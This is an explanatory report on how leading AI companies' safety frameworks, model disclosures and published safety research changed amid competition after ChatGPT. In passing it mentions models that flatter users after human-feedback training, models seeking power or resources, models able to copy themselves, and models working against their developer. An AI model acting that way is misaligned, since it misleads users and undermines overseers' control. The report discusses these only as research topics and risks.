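Anthropic published its framework first, in September 2023. The original Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on those that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. Level 3 would cover models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic promised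 to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic also planned for the risk that a model would become dangerous between tests. It would test a model every three months and each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning when a model's effective compute reached one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level.

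The other three companies followed over the next 17 months:

| Company | First version | Dangers covered | Strictest promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Misuse, such as for weapons or cyberattacks; models that can copy themselves | Pause training or delay release if safeguards aren't ready |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomous models | Stop developing a model that is still Critical after safeguards |
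| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; autonomous models; automated AI research | Put development or release on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards aren't ready |
| Meta | February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe |

Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safeguards. Looking back in a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) claimed some success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives this claim some support, because in it OpenAI noted that its new reports on models' abilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had influenced how it chose which dangers to track.

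Governments also pushed for safety policies and published reports. In July 2023 the four companies were among seven that made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models for serious risks before release and to publish reports on significant new models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the four and 12 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks within limits they had set.

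Google published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Meta published its own a week before the Paris summit, which suggests that it was responding more to the deadline than to a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) states that the policy also helped the company satisfy both sets of commitments. The frameworks are new safety work, but rivalry between the companies only partly explains them.

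### How the requirements changed

Anthropic's framework led the company to do extra work. To meet its level 3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It switched on the level 3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic credits the policy with leading it to develop these safeguards, and reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

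Anthropic also relaxed several of the original terms, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it activated level 3, it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

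Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said the three-month cycle had led staff to test often instead of thoroughly, and that nobody knew enough about such tests to justify a precise buffer. It also argued that the employees who could steal a model were too few to affect the risk much. Its reasons for the four changes are plausible, and it also added protections, including a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research. But all four changes made the policy easier to keep, and Anthropic narrowed the security standard just before it would have had to meet it.

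OpenAI also revised its framework. The original, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical and no longer tracked persuasion. One of OpenAI's reasons was that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. Competition had contributed to that pace, so it may have indirectly influenced the framework.

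*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had removed "unknown unknowns", a category for dangers that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI would now revise the framework once such dangers became known. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

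In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, a rating covered by the strictest part of its framework. The company paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September.

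The 2025 framework would require OpenAI to halt development of such a model, but only until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Since OpenAI writes that standard, it controls how long the halt lasts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August OpenAI was already rewriting the whole framework because its models were approaching or crossing the old thresholds.

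A company that rewrites its rules just as they begin to apply could be loosening them or learning from experience. At least some of OpenAI's changes made its rules stricter. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it now used safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases.

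### Clauses about rivals

In 2023 Anthropic refused to let other companies' models affect its safety standards. It measured a model's danger against what people could already do without advanced AI, for example with a search engine. It might lower a model's safety level if defences improved or dangerous information became widely available. But to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not lower the level just because another company's model was equally dangerous. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions.

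By mid-2025, three of the companies had added provisions about rivals to their safety frameworks. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless other developers adopted them too. It warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April, which it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

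In a footnote to its May 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Meta's framework has no such clause among its main promises, but the word "uniquely" could have a similar effect. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it.

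All these clauses depend on marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what already exists. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and one company's unprotected model will help them all. If a second company blocks their requests, it pays for safeguards but stops nobody, because the attackers can use the first company's model. Anthropic reasoned in much the same way when it released Claude after similar chatbots had become available.

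The argument is weaker if the second model is more capable or some attackers don't know about the first, because the second model's safeguards then still prevent harm. If every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival limits this effect, but OpenAI could meet it with safeguards only slightly stronger than the rival's.

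OpenAI's framework also limits the effect of rivals in how it rates models. To decide whether a model is High for biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares the help the model gives with the help available from tools in 2021. A rival's new model therefore can't lower the rating of OpenAI's own model, though it can still give OpenAI a reason to reduce its safeguards.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic will not commit to following them on its own.

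Anthropic replaced its old promise to pause with three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and delay development and release until it can, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
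| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's first commitment applies only while the company is ahead, so it has not promised to delay anything if it is level with a careless competitor. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which predicts the most risk-taking when competitors are level, because a company with no lead cannot slow down for safety without falling behind.

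Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might also pause in other circumstances, and in the policy in force since July it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment at the time, when the commercial cost of a pause would be greatest.

Anthropic described the reason for the change as a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe. Anthropic gave three other reasons:

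- Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had little evidence with which to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards by itself. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible to protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

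The third reason would apply even to a company with no competitors, but that company could pause without losing customers or its place at the frontier. Competition therefore makes an unattainable standard much harder to keep.

Many outsiders believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an article by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz considered oversimplified but not wrong. He reported that many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

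Others pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter replied that Anthropic could have written from the start that its promise depended on other companies, if it had meant that. The commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change.

The new policy restrains Anthropic less than the old one but requires it to disclose more. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and set public safety goals, though it does not treat the goals as binding. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that it adds little to the risk rivals already create, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. In that case, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

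These clauses are unusually direct evidence about competition because the companies themselves wrote that a rival's conduct could change their safeguards. They wrote this in public documents, where the admission was bound to attract criticism. When a company reorganises a team or rushes a test, outsiders have to guess at the motive. Successive versions of Anthropic's policy also show how one company's position changed. In 2023 it would not use other companies' models to excuse its own, by 2025 it reserved the right to do so, and in 2026 it rebuilt the policy around what other companies do.

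However, the clauses show what companies expect to do under pressure, not what they have done. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The second commitment in the table shows that a conditional promise can also encourage caution. If competitors believe Anthropic will match their safeguards, they lose less by being careful. Askell and colleagues identified this lower loss as one of the conditions for cooperation.

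### Late and missing system cards

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card, which described the model's tests and known risks, on the same day. But in the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and computing power, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety.

Two years later, companies no longer reliably published such documents on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, Google's name for a system card, until about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been generally available since February, still had no card in early April. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul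 commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its system card. That April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The White House commitments cover only "significant" new models, and companies decide which ones qualify. OpenAI's argument is reasonable if GPT-4.1 added no dangerous abilities to those of earlier models, but outsiders would use a system card to check that.

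When a company publishes a model card after releasing the model, users and researchers lack the test results during the weeks when most people first try it. The company may still have finished the tests on time and been writing them up. Competition is a likely cause of the delay, because a launch date affects sales and a card's publication date rarely does.

Even a model card published on time may not describe the model that people use a few months later, because developers can change a chatbot's filters, instructions or underlying model without announcing it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies on how well outsiders could follow such changes. They asked, for example, whether a company publishes a change log and whether its safety reports identify the exact version tested. Out of 37 possible points, OpenAI got 23, Anthropic 20, Google 18 and Meta 8.

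Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested. Six of the nine also had terms of service that could discourage independent testing. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so a difference of two or three points means little. The finding that outsiders couldn't match a model to its safety report is firmer, because the researchers searched specifically for exceptions.

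### Transparency and safety scorecards

Two scorecards have tracked the companies over several editions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much a developer discloses. It awards one point for each of 100 items on topics such as training data, computing power, the people who label the data, risk tests and how customers use the model. The index doesn't measure how safe a product is, so a company can get full marks for a dangerous one if it discloses every item.

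The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its staff collect evidence in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A panel of independent experts then grades each company in each area, and the institute averages the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

| Company | Transparency, October 2023 | Transparency, May 2024 | Transparency, December 2025 | Safety, December 2024 | Safety, July 2025 | Safety, December 2025 |
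|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |

The transparency scores rose and then fell, but the researchers also changed their methods. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same 100 items but asked companies to submit reports. Some companies disclosed new information in response, which accounts for part of the rise. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the items to be more demanding, so a company could lose points without disclosing less.

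Comparing companies within an edition avoids most of this problem. Meta had the highest transparency score of the four in 2023 and 2024 and the lowest in 2025. Its score fell 29 points between the last two editions, while Anthropic's fell 5 and Google's fell 6. Stricter criteria alone would probably not have affected one company so much more than the others, so Meta very likely became less open compared with its rivals.

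The safety grades have improved for all four companies, but the institute changed both the panel's membership and the number of indicators between editions (42 in the first, 33 in the second and 35 in the third). Small gains, such as Anthropic's rise from 2.64 to 2.67, could easily come from a different mix of graders. OpenAI's rise of almost a full grade point in a year is harder to explain that way. But none of the four scored higher than a D in either 2025 edition for its plans to keep control of AI systems much smarter than people.

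Both scorecards can rank the companies and suggest recent trends, but they began after ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show whether the launch made companies safer or more open than they had been in 2022.

### Reports on social impact

One dataset does include models from before ChatGPT. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers published about 186 models released between 2018 and 2025. It scored each model's reports on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and sensitive content such as hate speech. A topic got 0 if the developer reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation and 3 for results with enough detail to understand them.

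Reuel and colleagues give average scores for each quarter, which can be weighted by the number of models to compare the periods before and after the launch. The table leaves out the last quarter of 2022 because ChatGPT came out during it.

| Topic | 20 models, 2018 to September 2022 | 159 models, January 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Bias | 1.25 | 0.65 |
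| Environmental costs | 1.55 | 0.51 |
| Average of all seven topics | 0.87 | 0.52 |

Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies, so new developers that never reported much could explain only part of the overall decline. Meta published detailed evaluations of bias for its early language models, up to Llama 2 in July 2023, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reports by Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

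The drop was much smaller for sensitive content than for bias or environmental costs. Interviews with ten people who worked for developers help explain why. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that business customers focus on toxic content because they worry about their reputations, and that they care less about bias. Askell and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern for harms that customers don't notice or that fall on other people.

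Secrecy about computing power probably contributed too, because outsiders could estimate how much computing went into a model from a detailed account of its energy use. But interviewees also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. One said that their company played down bias because of the political climate, and another that companies avoided the topic of the environment because it had become touchy and could make them look bad.

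The scores measure only what companies publish, so a company that tests for bias but doesn't publish the results gets a 0. The study also excludes dangers such as biological weapons, which are the main focus of the safety frameworks. This helps explain why Anthropic has the highest grades in the AI Safety Index but the lowest average score of the four companies here. Anthropic averages 0.51, OpenAI 0.74, Meta 1.18 and Google 1.30. After ChatGPT's launch, all four companies wrote policies on catastrophic risks, while developers as a group reported less on bias and environmental impact. Measuring only one of these changes would give the wrong idea of how their safety work changed.

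## Published safety research

AI safety research has grown many times over since ChatGPT's launch, but most of the new papers have come from outside the leading AI companies. The companies themselves publish a good deal of safety research, particularly on problems whose solutions also improve chatbots, but they keep much of their other research secret. This secrecy makes their record harder to interpret, because safety can look like a growing part of a company's work even if the company is doing no more of it.

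### What three companies studied

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on "safe AI development", which they defined as technical work that makes large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They read the companies' websites and searched a public collection of preprints for titles containing safety-related words. They included a paper if one of the companies had published it on its website or employed its first author. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each in the category that fitted it best.

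| Topic | What the researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, including judgments of answers that people struggle to assess | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Work out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
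| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency to gather resources or influence | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Make models report accurately what they have worked out | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that come with proofs of how they will behave | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Make a model worse at particular dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
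| Model organisms | Create a simple model with a known fault, such as deception, and try out remedies on it | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems that interact with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 | 0% |

Three of the world's leading AI companies together published fewer than three such papers a month. The count covers 11 months before ChatGPT's launch and 20 after it, so it doesn't show whether the launch changed the amount of research or its topics. Splitting the papers by date would not fully solve this, because Delaney and colleagues counted only DeepMind's papers until April 2023 and those of the merged Google DeepMind afterwards. Papers by former Google Brain staff would therefore look like new safety research.

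The search also missed some work. In *IAPS*, a LessWrong discussion of the count, a commenter who knew the field estimated that the data left out about half of DeepMind's interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues replied that most of the missing papers were not linked on DeepMind's website and had none of the search's keywords in their titles. This affects comparisons between companies, because most of the interpretability papers in the count are Anthropic's.

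### Safety research that improves products

Delaney and colleagues also considered why a company would pay for each kind of research. It might improve the company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed as a safety method, made ChatGPT both less harmful and more pleasant to use. It also reduces replies that regulators might prohibit, such as advice on committing crimes.

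Some research in this category takes longer to become useful. RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which will get harder as models start to do work that few people understand. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments and a person decides which is right. Researchers have also had a weak model supervise a stronger one, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In 2024 debate was not developed enough to use in products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques they could use soon, because these would bring faster and more certain benefits.

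The 39% figure therefore combines research that helps sell chatbots with research that may not matter commercially for years. Leaving out the whole category would reduce the total from 80 papers to 49, but it would also exclude the work on scalable oversight, which addresses one of the main long-term problems in alignment.

Interpretability research is less closely tied to sales. Few customers notice progress in it, but it can impress the researchers a company wants to hire, and a better understanding of models may eventually help developers improve them. Laws that require companies to explain an AI system's decisions would also favour a company that could already do so. Delaney and colleagues thought that Anthropic's large share of interpretability papers might reflect its values and history more than any general commercial incentive. If so, almost a quarter of the companies' safety papers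 depended heavily on the interests of one company.

Some safety research could make a product less valuable. A business that lets an AI agent run its supply chain wants the agent to make complicated plans and pursue its goals persistently, and the same tendencies could lead a more capable system to seek power. Suppressing them might make the agent safer but less useful. The companies published only three papers on power-seeking, as one would expect if commercial incentives guided their choice of topics. But researchers had also seen few examples of power-seeking outside controlled experiments, so they had less to study.

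Competition can affect whether a company does useful safety research and whether it publishes the results. If a training method makes models safer and more capable, publishing it helps rivals. A company might therefore do more of this research under competitive pressure but publish less of it. Delaney and colleagues also pointed out that papers on robustness can show attackers how to get around a model's defences. A company that publishes little on robustness may be neglecting the problem, or it may be withholding its work to protect users.

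### Companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined a much larger set of papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk" and "alignment", then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. Their definition of safety research was wider than Delaney and colleagues' and included bias, privacy, policy and the effects of products already on the market.

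Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

That gap is modest and covers only published research. It is also weak evidence about Meta. Strauss and colleagues collected papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from Meta's, and after dividing the credit they counted only 64 generative AI papers from Meta, compared with 969 from Google DeepMind. Meta had large research teams and a tradition of publishing, so the database probably missed much of its work.

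The companies' topics also changed. Strauss and colleagues found rapid growth in papers on alignment and testing, most of which study models before release. The companies paid less attention to bias and what happens once people use the models. High-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright made up 4% of their papers, compared with 6% at the universities. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies 8, although the universities had only a little over twice as many papers overall.

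These figures come from searches for particular words in titles and abstracts, so they miss papers that use other terms. They also exclude system cards, where companies report some of their tests for persuasion and other risks. But the companies' declining interest in bias matches the fall in bias evaluations that Reuel and colleagues found in developers' reports on their models.

Strauss and colleagues blamed both commercial incentives and a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic dangers. Companies have a reason not to publish evidence that their products mislead patients or encourage dependence, because it could help people sue them. University researchers don't have this motive, but they can't study how people use chatbots as closely without the companies' records. The philosophy is a weaker explanation for a change over time, since concern about catastrophe helped motivate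 the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic before ChatGPT. It could still explain part of the shift if better models made those dangers seem closer.

Companies have published some unflattering research about products people already use. Anthropic's researchers studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. A model trained on human feedback can therefore learn to flatter. Fixing this may make the chatbot less popular, so safety and sales can conflict here. Strauss and colleagues counted six company papers on behavioural risks like this, after dividing credit for joint papers. They found none from companies or universities on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

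### Growth across the field

A rise in one company's safety papers means little unless it is compared with other researchers' work from the same period. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides a baseline, covering 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classified its main subject as AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability of ordinary AI systems, or something else. Safety meant research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and discrimination and privacy counted as ethics.

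A separate tracker used a similar method for three of the same conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main ones for machine learning. The table shows safety papers as a share of all accepted papers in both datasets.

| Year | Ten conferences (Silva) | Three machine-learning conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 2021 and 2022 combined | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
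| 2025 | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| 2026 | Not covered | 8.3%, without NeurIPS |

In Silva's data, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The similarity between the two columns is only limited evidence that the counts are accurate, because both include many of the same papers and both used language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to classify them. Silva also used a model from a different family to repeat part of the work. Their classifications matched closely on which papers might concern safety or ethics, but less closely on whether that concern was central enough for a paper to count. A stricter or looser standard would change the count in any year, but is unlikely to remove a rise this large.

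The biggest increase came between 2023 and 2024, about when research begun after ChatGPT's launch would be expected to reach conferences. Part of the rise follows from the definition, because highly capable language models barely existed in 2020 and few people could study how to secure them. Research of every kind on such models has expanded since, so the counts don't show that AI researchers as a group became more cautious.

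The number of safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, a more than fifteenfold increase. A company that tripled its safety papers over the same period would still have fallen far behind the field's growth.

Researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers for which the tracker had the full text, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. That makes at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total, and someone from another institution led many of them. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a company, safety organisation or funder on the tracker's list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible connection to the groups that had dominated the subject.

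Counting conference papers understates the companies' output, because the companies publish many of their results as reports or posts on their own websites. They appear more prominent on other measures. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, Google is among the largest producers of safety-related articles, alongside Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities. Strauss and colleagues found that other researchers had cited the safety papers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than those of any of the six universities.

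Citation totals can depend heavily on a few famous papers. The data Strauss and colleagues used left out about 13,000 citations to a 2022 OpenAI paper on human feedback. Including them would have raised OpenAI's citation total for all its generative AI research by nearly three-quarters.

A lack of company papers on a safety topic is weaker evidence of competitive pressure when the rest of the field neglected the topic too. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety or control among the companies' 80. Almost everyone neglected these topics, including academics, who had no products to sell. In Silva's data, only 19 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about multi-agent safety and only two about control. If the companies had chosen topics in the same proportions as everyone else, their expected output would have been less than one paper on each.

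The lack of research on real-world use is similarly widespread. Fewer than 1% of the conference papers on safety used evidence from deployed systems, and about 1% studied people, while 94% relied on automated measurements. Automated tests are cheap and fast, and they let researchers compare many models, so universities have reasons to prefer them too.

The companies' retreat from bias research, by contrast, needs an explanation specific to them, because the field as a whole did not show the same decline. In Silva's data, ethics research, which includes work on bias, stayed at between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout the period. Possible explanations include commercial pressure and the political and legal risks of publishing evidence that a product discriminates.

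### Google DeepMind's publication limits

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals before publication, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quoted the newspaper as saying the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing "the transformer papers", in which Google described the design that ChatGPT and its rivals use.

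The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the rules were meant to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests. The scientists' accounts are more direct evidence of competition's influence than a publication count, but they concern research in general, and the reports don't give separate figures for safety.

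Such rules can raise safety's share of a company's publications even if its safety work doesn't change. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 papers a year at a steady rate: 10 on safety, 60 on strategic generative AI and 30 on other subjects such as biology.

| Publication policy | Safety papers published | All papers published | Safety's apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 10 | 100 | 10% |
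| Six-month embargo on strategic papers, first year | 10 | 70 | 14% |
| Six-month embargo, later years | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Never publish strategic papers | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Never publish strategic papers, and withhold three safety papers that reveal faults | 7 | 37 | 19% |

The laboratory does the same amount of safety research in every row. An embargo raises safety's apparent share only in its first year, when the strategic papers from the second half of the year have not yet come out. After that, delayed papers from the previous year fill the gap. The share stays higher only if the laboratory never publishes some papers, which may happen if researchers must persuade several colleagues that publication is worthwhile and eventually give up. In the last row, safety's apparent share almost doubles even though the public sees 30% less safety research than under full publication.

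DeepMind may have withheld some safety research too. Former scientists told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to release studies that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. Sherwood News reported in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* that DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Some research on weaknesses is safety research, such as a paper showing that a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The reports don't establish how many of the withheld papers were of this kind, so the effect on DeepMind's safety publications could be large or negligible.

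DeepMind had been publishing less before these reports appeared. Strauss and colleagues found that papers on generative AI declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggested that the causes were deliberate secrecy and DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the developer of Gemini, a commercial product. ChatGPT's success contributed to both.

However, the number of papers also fell at Microsoft and at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, three universities that had no chatbots to protect. Over the same year, the ten conferences in Silva's study accepted 35% more papers. Leading universities are unlikely to have published less on generative AI while the field was expanding, so part of the drop probably comes from gaps in the database. DeepMind's larger fall is harder to explain this way, especially since its own researchers later described the restrictions.

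The 16% that Strauss and colleagues found for companies is probably higher than safety's true share of the companies' research, because companies don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable. If they published all their safety papers but only a quarter of the rest, for example, the true share would be about 4.5%. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual proportions.

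### Counting posts on company websites

One count covers research that three companies had published on their own websites by 2025: 59 posts by OpenAI since 2016, 86 by Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers in DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. By this estimate, safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

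Readers found that the count left out Anthropic's second website, which is for its alignment research. One reader listed 15 missing posts as examples, including a joint exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested models for signs of misalignment. That is a large omission against a total of 86, and if most of the missing posts are recent, it could account for much of Anthropic's apparent decline. A real decline would fit the idea that a company becomes more commercial as it competes for customers.

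Another objection was that the totals used to calculate each company's safety share are not comparable. DeepMind publishes much scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which makes safety look like a small part of its research. Anthropic has few such projects. All three companies publish little about how they make their language models more capable, so the largest part of their research is missing from the comparison. A more useful figure would be the share of each company's work on its most advanced models that goes to safety, but outsiders can't calculate it from publications.

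The trends are also statistically uncertain. With only 59 posts over about nine years, OpenAI's share in any one year depends on a handful of titles, and the companies' ranges of plausible values overlap or nearly overlap. A company's website also reflects what it wants to advertise. If Anthropic had kept the same proportion of its researchers on safety but published more posts about its coding products, its measured share would still have fallen.

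A minor experiment adds as much to each of these counts as a major discovery. The forum post *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* describes an attempt to correct for this by having safety researchers score each paper for quality. Its author gave up, expecting trouble finding scorers. The author also thought a small company deserves more credit than a large one for the same number of good papers, but found company size too hard to measure.

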